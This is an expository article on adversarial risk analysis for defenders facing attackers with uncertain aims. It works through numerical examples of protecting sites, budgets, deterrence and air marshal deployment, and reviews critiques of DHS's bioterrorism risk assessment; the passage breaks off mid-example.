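# Adversarial risk analysis for defenders who are unsure what the attacker wants

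## The problem of protecting against an attacker whose aims are uncertain

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for choosing a protection against an attacker with his own aims. The analyst advises only the defender. The defender (by convention "she", with the attacker as "he") puts probabilities on what the attacker values and believes, uses them to work out how likely each attack is under each protection she could buy, and picks the protection with the best expected result for herself. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the method from 2009 onwards, first for auctions and then for terrorism. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, present it as an alternative to game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result for each depends on what the others do.

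### Why an attack differs from an accident

Suppose a city has a harbour and a stadium. Losing the harbour would cost it 100 units and losing the stadium 60. A storm that strikes either site destroys it with probability 0.8. The city can afford to strengthen one site, which cuts that probability to 0.2 there, or both, which cuts it to 0.4 at each. Forecasters expect one storm, which will strike the harbour with probability 0.7 and the stadium with probability 0.3.

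| Protection | Expected loss from a strike on the harbour | Expected loss from a strike on the stadium | Overall, with the harbour at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 48 | 70.4 |
| Harbour only | 20 | 48 | 28.4 |
| Stadium only | 80 | 12 | 59.6 |
| Both in part | 40 | 24 | 35.2 |

The city should strengthen the harbour.

The city now faces an attacker instead of a storm. He can strike once and sees what the city has built. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, analysed a two-site problem of this kind (the numbers here are invented). Bier's attacker multiplies each site's value to him by his chance of success there and strikes where the product is larger. The defender does not know his values. Experts tell her that, as things stand, he will attack the harbour with probability 0.7. Both sites are equally exposed, so this means there is a 0.7 chance that he values the harbour more.

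Once she strengthens the harbour, his chance of success is 0.2 there and 0.8 at the stadium, so he will still attack the harbour only if it is worth more than four times as much to him. If she gives that a probability of 0.3, her expected loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 48 = 39.6, well above the 28.4 in the table. If she spreads the money, the sites stay equally exposed, the forecast stays at 0.7, and she expects to lose 35.2. Spreading is now the better choice. The experts' forecast was sound, but it was for an unprotected city.

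Bier concludes from the same mechanism that a site can be too secure. Suppose an attacker values the harbour three times as much as the stadium. If an attack would succeed with probability 0.2 at the harbour and 0.8 at the stadium, he strikes the stadium, and the city expects to lose 48. If the city let the harbour's protection decay until the probability there rose to 0.4, and left the stadium as it was, he would strike the harbour instead and the expected loss would fall to 40. Weakening protection cannot reduce storm losses this way, because a storm's path does not depend on how well each site is protected.

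### Some terms

A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The city's losses are utilities with the sign reversed.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. To work one out, an analyst normally assumes that the players' utilities and probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. In a *full-knowledge model*, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly, which game theorists call "complete information". Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguishes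 this from "perfect information". Complete information concerns the rules of the game, including payoffs, while perfect information concerns the moves already made. The attacker who inspects the harbour has perfect information about the city's move, but the city has incomplete information about him because it doesn't know his payoffs.

Harsanyi's paper addressed a regress that seems to arise from incomplete information. If neither player knows the other's payoffs, the first player's choice depends on what he thinks the second wants, what he thinks the second thinks he wants, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that a lottery, held before play begins, gives each player a *type*, meaning everything he privately knows about his own payoffs and beliefs. Each player sees only his own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, which are called the *common prior*. An equilibrium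 of such a game is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. In the two-site case, the attacker's type would be the value he places on each site, and he would know exactly what probabilities the defender had assigned to his possible types.

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, find the assumption of a common prior unrealistic. They argue that computing the equilibrium would require each side to disclose its true beliefs about the other, which both sides in counterterrorism try to conceal. Even if a common prior is only an idealisation, a defender deciding how to protect a harbour must still choose whose beliefs to use in the calculation, and she can vouch only for her own.

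### Attacks as random events

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) treated terrorists much as the city treated its storm. Its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. It used an event tree, a method from nuclear reactor safety in which a diagram branches at every step on the way to a disaster and each branch has a probability. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in a review that DHS commissioned, the tree had 17 stages, including the group's choice of target, its choice of agent and the chances of interdiction. Experts gave a range for each probability, and the software drew from those ranges 500 times per agent. The assessment assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices exactly as it would to equipment failures.

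The National Research Council's 2008 review concluded that, for an intelligent opponent, the probability of a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

Five members of the review committee restated the case that year in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They imagined the same method applied before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look negligible. The argument is vivid but weak, because any fully specified scenario should have a small probability, and a tree makes up for that by adding over a great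 many scenarios. Multiplication is harmless if the probabilities are right, and the real problem is that they stay fixed when the defence changes.

DHS did not accept the criticism. In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed the terrorists' objectives and ways of deciding, so the probabilities already accounted for the opponent's intelligence. One committee member had conceded at a meeting that this was possible. The harbour case shows why the reply is incomplete. An expert can consider the attacker's aims carefully, correctly estimate a probability of 0.7, and still mislead a defender who applies that figure to a protected harbour. The defender would need a new forecast for every protection on her list, and an assessment that mainly ranks agents does not provide these. DHS later undertook to adopt the review's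 "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future assessments.

### Attackers with known payoffs, and the worst case

Operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School had meanwhile gone to the other extreme and made the attack wholly predictable. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, give a subway system as an example. Attackers will send teams to *b* stations, and the city has enough teams to guard *m* of them. Station *k* is worth *c*ₖ to the city, and the model gives the attacker the same valuations. Write *x*ₖ = 1 if the city guards station *k* and *y*ₖ = 1 if he attacks it. A guarded station yields him nothing, so the city solves

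min over *x* of [ max over *y* of Σ *c*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ)*y*ₖ ].

The inner maximum gives the attacker's best reply to a given placement of guards, and the outer minimum gives the placement for which that reply does the least damage. Here the city guards the *m* most valuable stations and the attacker hits the next *b*. In a pipeline network or a power grid, the damage from losing one part depends on which others are gone, so the best placement is far from obvious and the optimisation is useful.

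This repairs the fault in the event trees, because the attack now depends on the defence. The weak point is the assumption about what the attacker values. Bier objects that a target's worth to him may also depend on its propaganda value and on the difficulty of the attack, and quotes the risk analyst Gordon Woo's remark that a strike meant to inspire al-Qaeda's followers needs a target "recognizable in the Middle East". An analyst can put different payoffs into the model, but the advice is only as reliable as those payoffs. If the defender is certain that the attacker values the harbour five times as much as the stadium, she should protect only the harbour, where she still expects him to attack, and her expected loss is 20. If he actually values it three times as much, he attacks the stadium and her expected loss is 48. Spreading the money would have kept it to 40.

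Brown and colleagues have a good answer to this, that they do not need to be right about the attacker. They hold that civilian planners should prepare for what is possible, not for what they subjectively judge likely. The worst attacker a defender can face is one who wants exactly what hurts her most, so a plan that limits the damage he can do also limits the damage from anyone else with the same resources. In the table, the defender's expected loss is at most 40 against any attacker if she spreads the money, but it could reach 48 if she protects only the harbour and 80 if she protects only the stadium. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derive the same contrast more generally. They find that the best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads them to reduce the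 damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Worst-case planning ignores evidence about which aims are more likely, and this can raise the defender's expected loss. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.6 that the attacker values the harbour more than four times as much as the stadium, 0.3 that he prefers the harbour by a smaller margin, and 0.1 that he prefers the stadium. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 48 = 31.2 if she protects the harbour alone, and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 24 = 38.4 if she spreads the protection, which is the worst-case choice. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* defends one worst-case model as properly conservative. DHS thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists would know which early choices would end in the most deaths, when the government's own models could not always predict this.

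*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) suggests an intermediate approach, in which the defender considers every probability of attack consistent with what she knows and minimises her largest expected loss over that set. If she can say only that the attacker has at least a 0.5 chance of still attacking a protected harbour, her expected loss is at most 34 if she protects it, but could be 40 if she spreads her defences.

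### How adversarial risk analysis arose

ARA grew out of the idea that a player can treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that the player should put a probability on each thing the opponent might do, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa likewise wanted to advise one party using a probabilistic description of how the others would behave. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a 2009 talk by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, argues for this one-sided approach because an equilibrium doesn't provide advice for one party in particular, and a game may have several equilibria.

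The standing objection, which Harsanyi raised against Kadane and Larkey, is that it is unclear where the probabilities should come from. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema offered a partial answer for terrorism. They modelled the attacker's problem from the defender's side, using single best guesses for his probabilities and utilities, and made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for him. Rios and Rios Insua point out that this is wrong for an attacker who maximises expected utility, because he would choose the attack with the highest expected utility.

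In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) assume that the attacker takes his best option, but that the defender is unsure of the utilities and probabilities that make it best. Her uncertainty about those becomes uncertainty about his choice. When the city protected its harbour, for example, a probability of 0.3 on his valuations became a probability of 0.3 on his attack. David Banks had sat on the committee that reviewed the event trees, and adversarial risk analysis (ARA) meets the committee's demand that attack probabilities be outputs of the analysis. The 2009 paper mainly applied ARA to auctions. Rios and Rios Insua then applied it to the standard models of counterterrorism, and Banks, Rios and Rios Insua published a book, also called *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, in 2015.

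### Three kinds of uncertainty

An event tree represents everything the defender does not know as probabilities on branches. Banks and colleagues describe ARA as separating her uncertainty into three parts.

*Aleatory uncertainty* is uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have acted. For example, an attack on the strengthened harbour succeeds with probability 0.2. Engineers can estimate this probability with ordinary risk analysis, as they would for a storm.

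*Epistemic uncertainty* concerns the attacker's values, beliefs and resources. The National Research Council noted that DHS could have replaced each range of probabilities in its event tree with the mean without changing the analysis. Replacing the attacker's uncertain values with their means, however, makes the forecast wrong. For example, a defender may estimate that, on average, the attacker values the harbour three times as much as the stadium. If she treats that average as the truth, she will be certain that he won't attack a protected harbour, even though her own beliefs gave a probability of 0.3 that he would.

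An attacker's beliefs matter as much as his values, and he may improve them before he acts. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who wants only to succeed and has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that toll either to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker has only those odds to go on, he chooses B, and guarding against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives. If he can first find out whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it will not and switches to A. Guarding against both plans is then better, saving an expected 576,000 lives. What the attacker can learn therefore changes the defender's best decision, even though his aim stays the same.

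*Concept uncertainty* is uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions. He may maximise expected utility, look for an equilibrium, or follow a rule of thumb. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who gets hold of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He carries out the middle one, so his reading the ranking makes it wrong. Another attacker, unsure which plan would work, adopts whichever one the experts think most likely to succeed, so almost any ranking would turn out to be right.

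## Choosing a protection that the attacker will see

An attacker can usually inspect a vehicle barrier, a screening station or a strengthened wall before deciding where to strike. In the *sequential defend-attack problem*, the defender chooses a protection, and the attacker observes it before choosing his attack. Bier concedes that it is pessimistic to assume the attacker sees everything, but thinks this is close to the truth for costly construction. This is also the easiest case for ARA, because the attacker has seen the protection and the defender doesn't have to estimate what he would guess about it.

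### The procedure

In notation close to that of Banks and colleagues, let *d* be a protection the defender could choose, *a* an attack the attacker could make and *s* an outcome, such as the loss of a site. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. She writes down her own utility u_D(d, a, s) for each outcome, and the probability p_D(s|d, a) of outcome *s* if she chooses *d* and he chooses *a*. Her expected utility when protection *d* meets attack *a* is

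   ψ_D(d, a) = Σₛ u_D(d, a, s) p_D(s|d, a).

2. The attacker has utilities u_A(d, a, s) and probabilities p_A(s|d, a) of his own, which she does not know. She puts a probability distribution *F* on them to express what she believes. Analysts write the uncertain quantities as U_A and P_A and call them *random utilities* and *random probabilities*. The attacker knows his own mind, and the randomness lies only in her knowledge of it.

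3. She draws one complete attacker from *F*, meaning one definite set of utilities uₖ and probabilities pₖ. For every protection *d* she then finds his best attack:

   bₖ(d) = the attack *a* with the largest Σₛ uₖ(d, a, s) pₖ(s|d, a).

4. She repeats the draw *J* times, where *J* is a large number, and counts. Her attack forecast for protection *d* is

   p_D(a|d) ≈ (number of draws in which bₖ(d) = a) ÷ J.

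   Estimating a probability by drawing many random cases and counting is called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

5. She averages her own expected utility over the attacks she forecasts:

   ψ_D(d) = Σₐ ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d).

6. She chooses the protection with the largest ψ_D(d).

Each draw represents one possible attacker. The defender solves the attacker's problem for each draw and then averages the results. If she averaged his valuations first, she would get the full-knowledge answer instead. She also makes a separate forecast for each protection, which the city in the harbour example did not have.

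*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) sets out a similar method for an attacker who cannot see the protection. Each draw must then include the attacker's probabilities for what the defender has done, which are much harder for her to judge than his aims.

### Two sites and one protection

Suppose the defender is responsible for a waterworks (site 1) and a monument (site 2) and can protect only one of them. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at an unprotected site and 0.2 at a protected one. She loses 200 if site 1 falls and 60 if site 2 falls. The attacker agrees with her about the chances of success, and she knows that he values the monument at 100. He values the waterworks at *v*, which she thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40.

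Her expected losses are:

| | He attacks site 1 | He attacks site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She protects site 1 | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |
| She protects site 2 | 0.8 × 200 = 160 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |

If the defender protects site 1, an attack there is worth 0.2*v* to the attacker, which is at most 8, while an attack on site 2 is worth 80. He attacks site 2 in every draw of *v*, so her expected loss is 48.

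If she protects site 2, an attack there is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to him and an attack on site 1 is worth 0.8*v*, so he attacks site 1 when *v* exceeds 25. Suppose her first five draws of *v* are 7, 31, 18, 26 and 12. He would attack site 1 in two of the five, which gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for the probability that he does so. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the exact probability, (40 − 25) ÷ 40 = 0.375. Using the exact probability, her expected loss is 0.375 × 160 + 0.625 × 12 = 67.5, and she should protect site 1.

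An analyst with a full-knowledge model would use the average, *v* = 20. That attacker gains 16 from site 1 and 20 from a protected site 2, so he stays at site 2. The analyst therefore recommends protecting site 2 and predicts a loss of 12, but the defender's own beliefs imply a loss of 67.5. ARA's choice could not do worse in this comparison, because both choices are judged by her beliefs. The gap is large because the average attacker is just below the point at which he would switch to site 1, and she loses 160 if he switches.

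On the defender's beliefs, protecting site 1 leaves her expected loss the same as protecting nothing. With no protection, the attacker would gain at most 32 from site 1 and 80 from site 2, so he would attack site 2 and she would again expect to lose 48. Without better information, she should therefore not buy the protection. If she already owns it, she should use it at site 1, in case the attacker values the waterworks far more than she thinks possible.

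The defender can choose between the sites without a precise forecast. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker attacks site 2 when she protects it. Her expected loss from protecting site 2 is 12*q* + 160(1 − *q*), which is below 48 when *q* exceeds 112 ÷ 148, or about 0.757.

| What she believes about *v* | *q* | Expected loss if she protects site 1 | Expected loss if she protects site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
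| It is exactly 20 | 1 | 48 | 12 |
| Uniform on 0 to 40 | 0.625 | 48 | 67.5 |
| Uniform on 0 to 30 | 0.833 | 48 | 36.7 |

If the defender can rule out valuations above 30, she should protect site 2. Her best choice switches from site 1 to site 2 when the top of her range falls to about 33. A worst-case planner protects site 1 whatever the evidence about *v*, because the largest possible loss is 48 with site 1 protected and 160 with site 2 protected. When the defender has good reason to think that *v* is below 30, planning for the worst case raises her loss by 11.3.

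The attacker's beliefs about his chances of success can matter as much as his valuations. In the earlier example with *v* between 0 and 40, an attack on a protected site succeeds with probability 0.2. If the attacker thinks this probability is 0.1 and the defender protects site 2, he attacks site 1 whenever *v* exceeds 12.5, and her expected loss rises from 67.5 to 113.75. If he thinks it is 0.3, he attacks site 1 only when *v* exceeds 37.5, her expected loss falls to 21.25, and protecting site 2 becomes her best choice. A defender who overstates the strength of a protection may therefore drive the attacker to the site where he does her most harm.

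*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a case with both kinds of uncertainty. A company chooses among ten levels of computer security, from 0 (nothing extra) to 9 (safe but cumbersome). Each level costs €50,000 more than the one before, and a successful attack costs the company €7 million. The probability that an attack succeeds falls from 0.5 at level 0 to 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. The hacker gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. He likes risk, and a coefficient *e* sets how much.

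If the company knows that *e* = 1 and that the hacker shares its probabilities, it can work out that he will attack at any level up to 7 and give up at level 8, so it buys level 8. In the ARA version, *e* may be anything from 0 to 2 and the hacker's probabilities vary around the same averages, and the best choice is level 9. A hacker who puts his chance of success at 0.05 will still attack at level 8 if *e* is above about 1.15, and the company gives that a probability of about 0.4. Buying level 8 would therefore save the extra €50,000 that level 9 costs but leave the company with roughly a 2% chance of losing €7 million, an average loss of €140,000.

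Ekin and colleagues also varied the hacker's utilities and probabilities 10,000 times and solved the full-knowledge problem each time. Level 8, the original full-knowledge answer, was best in only 25% of the cases, while level 9 was best in 42%. In the worst case, staying at level 8 lost the company 42.5% of its achievable expected utility. The original answer was fragile because level 8 only just deterred the assumed hacker.

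### What it is worth to learn the attacker's valuation

Suppose the defender of the two sites could learn *v* before choosing which one to protect. With probability 0.625 she would find that it was below 25, protect site 2 and expect to lose 12. Otherwise she would protect site 1 and expect to lose 48. Her expected loss with the information is therefore 0.625 × 12 + 0.375 × 48 = 25.5. Without it, her expected loss is 48, so the information is worth 22.5 to her.

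A cruder report would be nearly as useful. If an informant could say only whether *v* was above or below 20, the defender's expected loss would fall to 30, making the report worth 18. A report of exactly how much the attacker valued the monument would be worth nothing, since she already knows. A report has value only if it could change her choice, which here depends only on whether *v* is above or below 25.

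In this example, information and protection are worth more together than apart, because protection alone saves the defender nothing and information would be useless without a protection to place. Bier cites Banks's suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be a better buy than a defence against a particular attack, as it would be here.

The defender cannot do worse on average by learning more, because the attacker reacts only to the protection he sees and she can ignore what she has learned. An example in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* (Wang 2013), a dissertation that Bier supervised, appears to contradict this, because the defender's expected loss sometimes rises as she becomes surer of what the attacker wants. But the example compares defenders who hold different beliefs, whereas the value of information concerns a single defender before and after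 she learns something. In the example, the attacker gives more and more weight to the one target feature that she knows he cares about, and that feature favours the site she values more. As the weight grows, she can concentrate her money better, but she also becomes surer that he wants that site, and the added danger can outweigh the benefit of better planning.

### Dividing a budget

Most defenders have money to divide among sites. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in a paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, give the full analysis that Bier's 2005 report summarises. The defender has a budget *B* and spends *x*ᵢ on site *i*. An attack there succeeds with probability pᵢ(xᵢ), which falls as she spends more, with each extra dollar helping less than the one before. No finite sum makes a site perfectly safe. The attacker's valuations are unknown to her, and he strikes the site where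 his valuation times his chance of success is largest. She chooses her spending to

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ) hᵢ(x), where Σᵢ xᵢ is at most B.

Here Lᵢ is the defender's loss if site *i* falls, and hᵢ(x) is her attack forecast, the probability she assigns to the attacker preferring site *i* after seeing the whole allocation *x*. The three economists present the problem as a game and look for its equilibrium, but the defender's calculation is the same as the one already described.

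In the two-site example, the defender does much better if she can divide her budget. Suppose the protection is a sum of money, and spending a share *x* of it on a site cuts the probability of a successful attack from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.25ˣ. All of the money gives 0.2, as before, and half gives 0.4. Wang uses an exponential curve of the same kind. With *v* uniform on 0 to 40, the defender does best to spend about 83% on site 2 and 17% on site 1. An attack then succeeds with probability 0.253 at site 2 and 0.632 at site 1. Even the attacker with the highest valuation, *v* = 40, gains no more from site 1 than from site 2, so every attacker she thinks possible strikes site 2. Her expected loss is 15.2, compared with 48 and 67.5 for the all-or-nothing choices. She can be sure that he will not attack site 1 only because she spends 17% of the budget there.

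Bier concludes that a defender with a fixed, divisible budget should always spend all of it. Wang proves that a defender with a large enough budget can make it almost certain that the attacker attacks whichever site she picks, by defending the others. She would naturally pick the site where an attack would do the least harm.

**Leaving a site undefended.** If the budget were only 60% as large, the defender of the two sites should spend all of it on the monument, even though her loss would be more than three times as large if the waterworks were destroyed. Attacking the monument would be worth 34.8 to the attacker, and attacking the undefended waterworks would be worth at most 32, so he would attack the monument and she would expect to lose 20.9. With a larger budget, she would strengthen the monument until he began to consider the waterworks, and she would then have to defend both.

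Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also find that, in general, it can be best to leave a site undefended when an attack there is sufficiently unlikely, even if an attack would be certain to succeed and some initial protection would cost little. This is more likely when money is short and the sites differ widely in value. Bier applies the result to American grants for preparing states against terrorism. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total, and these guarantees distributed 40% of the money equally, regardless of risk. Bier objects that spending on unlikely targets wastes money and can also push attacks towards more valuable places. The first objection is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the second, because if hardly anyone would attack Wyoming, protecting it can deflect hardly anyone to New York.

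The case for leaving sites undefended grows stronger as their number increases. Suppose a defender expects one attack on *N* sites that look identical to her, each worth 1,000, and can cut the chance that it succeeds from 0.8 to 0.2 by spending 5 per site. Protecting all of them reduces her expected loss by 600 and costs 5*N*, so it pays only if there are fewer than 120. Bier shows that as the number of identical sites grows, the defender eventually does best to protect none of them. If one site is more likely to be attacked than the rest, she should treat it as if it were the only one, sometimes even when she values it less than the others.

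**Hedging.** A defender who knew exactly how much the attacker valued each site could ignore her own valuations when deciding how to spend. Wang, citing the political scientist Robert Powell, explains that she would spend so as to make all the defended sites equally attractive to him. When she is unsure what he wants, her own losses matter too. In one of Wang's examples, a site has no appeal to the attacker on the one feature that the defender knows he cares about. But she allows that he may also care about something she has not thought of, so the best plan gives this site more than half the budget if it is valuable enough to her.

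The features that the defender lists as important to the attacker can also change the allocation. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, divided a budget among ten US urban areas using the rankings of a hypothetical expert. When they described the cities only by population and expected property loss, Washington received more money than San Francisco, although the expert thought San Francisco the likelier target and the defender valued it more. When they added air departures and bridge traffic, San Francisco received more.

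When each site has a different owner, each owner gains by pushing the attacker towards the others. For example, the measures that made the US mail safer may have moved some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. Bier finds that separate owners spend more in total than a single defender would, and are worse off once that spending is counted. Bier argues that insurance could help, because an insurer that covers many buildings bears the losses that one owner shifts to another.

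**Deterrence.** So far the attacker has always attacked something. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also let him stay at home unless the best attack is worth more than *K* to him, where *K* covers the cost of mounting it, the retaliation it may bring and whatever else he could do with his resources. Protection can then deter as well as deflect, but raising *K* does not always make it more useful. The two-site example, again with one indivisible protection and *v* uniform on 0 to 40, shows why:

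| Least gain that makes him attack (*K*) | Expected loss with no protection | Expected loss with the best use of the protection | What the protection saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 24 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 40 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *K* = 24, the defender should protect site 2. An attack there is worth only 20 to the attacker, so he gives up unless *v* exceeds 30, which has a probability of 0.25. At *K* = 40, protecting site 2 deters him completely. At *K* = 90, he would not attack even without protection. Bier applies this reasoning to September 11, 2001, arguing that the attacks revealed that al-Qaeda's threshold was lower than Americans had believed, and that spending on defence rose as a result.

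### Why the defender prefers to be seen

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson prove that, under their assumptions, a defender does at least as well by making her allocation of defences public as by keeping it secret. If the attacker would correctly work out a secret allocation, he would respond in the same way if she announced it, so she would lose nothing. By announcing a different allocation, she might steer him to a target where an attack would do less harm, which she cannot do with an allocation he never sees.

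The 83–17 split depends on the attacker seeing the protection at both sites. If he saw the money spent on the monument but thought the waterworks had no protection, he would attack the waterworks whenever *v* exceeded 31.6, and the defender's expected loss would rise from 15.2 to 38.5. The unseen money would still reduce her expected loss, which would be about 45.5 if she had spent nothing at the waterworks, but most of its benefit comes from his knowing about it.

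The proof assumes that the defender can divide protection finely and that the first dollar spent at each site helps most. Bier gives air marshals as a case where this fails. A marshal can't be divided between flights, so an airline that can't afford one on every flight does better to hide which flights have one. Likewise, if the protection for the two sites is indivisible, secretly choosing one at random, with the right odds, is better than publicly protecting either.

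Bier adds that the attacker in the model already knows what every site is worth to him. But a hacker looking for confidential files may not know which computer holds them, so a company can mislead him with a decoy. The model also sets the attacker's valuations before he sees the defences, so it leaves out hackers who attack a system because it is well defended. Finally, a defender who has guarded minor sites and neglected important ones may prefer to keep her defences secret, because disclosing them would direct the attacker to her weakest points.

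## Choosing a protection that the attacker will not see

Air marshals travel in plain clothes, so a hijacker must decide whether to board without knowing if any are on the flight. This is a *simultaneous defend-attack problem*, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The two need not act at the same moment, so a defence installed last year counts if the attacker can't find out about it.

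The attacker cannot see the protection, so he has to forecast it. He assigns a probability π_A(d) to each protection *d* that the defender may have chosen, and picks the attack that does best on average under those probabilities. To forecast his attack, the defender therefore needs beliefs about those probabilities as well as about what he values.

The waterworks and the monument show how much this can matter. The losses, valuations and chances of success are the same as before, and *v*, the attacker's value for the waterworks, is still uniform on 0 to 40, but now the attacker can't see which site the defender has protected. Let *r* be the probability he gives to the monument being the protected site. An attack on the monument is then worth 80 − 60*r* to him, and an attack on the waterworks is worth *v*(0.2 + 0.6*r*).

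If *r* is below 6/7 (about 0.86), he prefers the monument even when *v* is 40, so she should protect it and expect to lose 12. If he is certain that she has protected the monument, he attacks the waterworks with probability 0.375, the same as when he could see the protection. She should then protect the waterworks, which gives an expected loss of 45, compared with 67.5 if she protects the monument. Her best choice switches from the monument to the waterworks when *r* reaches 16/17 (about 0.94).

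She can't settle the value of *r* by asking what a clever attacker would expect. If he is sure that she will protect the monument, she should protect the waterworks. If he works that out, he will attack the monument, so she should protect the monument, and he can work that out too. Shouqiang Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who thought that this circle defeats the one-sided approach, because a player who tries to forecast his opponents from their point of view comes back to his original problem and must solve everyone's problem at once. ARA avoids the circle either by stopping the chain of reasoning at some depth or by requiring the beliefs along it to be consistent.

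### Nested beliefs and where to stop

Rios and Rios Insua end the defender's reasoning at the point where the defender has no more information. Let ψ_A(d, a) be the attacker's expected utility when he uses attack *a* against protection *d*. The defender reasons downwards as follows.

1. She wants the protection with the largest Σₐ ψ_D(d, a) π_D(a). Her attack forecast π_D(a) is the same for every protection, because he doesn't see which one she chose.
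2. To find π_D(a), she pictures him choosing the attack with the largest Σ_d ψ_A(d, a) π_A(d). She puts a distribution *F* on his utilities and probabilities, as in the sequential problem. She also needs a distribution Π_A for his forecast of her.
3. To find Π_A, she pictures him working through step 1 in her place. She needs a distribution *G* for what he takes her utilities and probabilities to be, and another for what he takes her attack forecast to be.
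4. To find that last distribution, she pictures him imagining her at step 2, and so on down.

At the first level where she lacks the information to continue, she assigns a probability directly to the choice in question. If she has no general impression to guide her, she uses a *noninformative* distribution, which favours no possibility over another, such as a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. She then works back up by Monte Carlo simulation, using the distribution at each level to forecast the choice one level higher, until she reaches π_D(a).

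Each level of reasoning gives the defender more to assess. Banks and colleagues count five quantities, including her own utilities and probabilities, if she directly assigns the attacker's forecast of her choice. If she instead derives that forecast from her decision problem as he sees it, she must assess seven, and every further level adds two.

For the stopping rule to apply, Rios and Rios Insua require the recommendation to stay the same when the bottom distribution changes. If it does not, something relevant remains unknown, and the defender should gather more intelligence before relying on the result.

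The two-site problem fails this test. Suppose the defender knows nothing about *r* and treats it as uniform between 0 and 1. The attacker then attacks the waterworks with a probability of only about 0.03, so she protects the monument and expects to lose 16.1. But she should protect the waterworks instead if *r* is above 0.94, as it would be for an attacker who had followed her reasoning. She should find out whether he has grounds to be so sure, such as an informant on her staff or a long record of her guarding the monument.

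### The air marshals

Rios and Rios Insua work through a case in which the US government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the country. The attacker decides whether to attempt a hijacking. The defender's own assessments are:

| | Utility if a hijacking succeeds | Utility otherwise | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected utility if he tries | Expected utility if he does not |
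|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 | 72 | 80 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 28 | 100 |

Marshals cost her 20 units of utility if nothing happens and save her 44 if he tries.

She thinks the threat comes from one of two classes of attacker. Class I has a probability of 0.8, and she believes that he can analyse her decision. Class II has a probability of 0.2, and she doesn't know how he would analyse it. A failed hijacking is worth 0 to either of them. Her other beliefs are:

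| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Value to him of a successful hijacking | 50 to 100, most likely 100 | 0 to 100, most likely 100 |
| Value to him of not trying | 0 to 50, most likely 0 | 0 to 100, most likely 0 |
| His estimate of success against marshals | Uniform, 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5, most likely 0 |
| His estimate of success without marshals | Uniform, 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1, most likely 1 |
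| His probability that she uses marshals | Derived from her problem as he sees it | Assigned directly, about 0.75 |
| Simulated probability that he tries | 0.84 | 0.39 |

For Class I, she goes down another level and models what he believes about her. She assumes he thinks a successful hijacking is worth between 0 and 40 to her and any other outcome between 60 and 100, with or without marshals. She also assumes he has only a vague idea of how often she expects hijackings to succeed, but knows she expects marshals to help. She has no information about what probability he thinks she gives to an attempt, so she makes it uniform from 0 to 1 and models no further levels.

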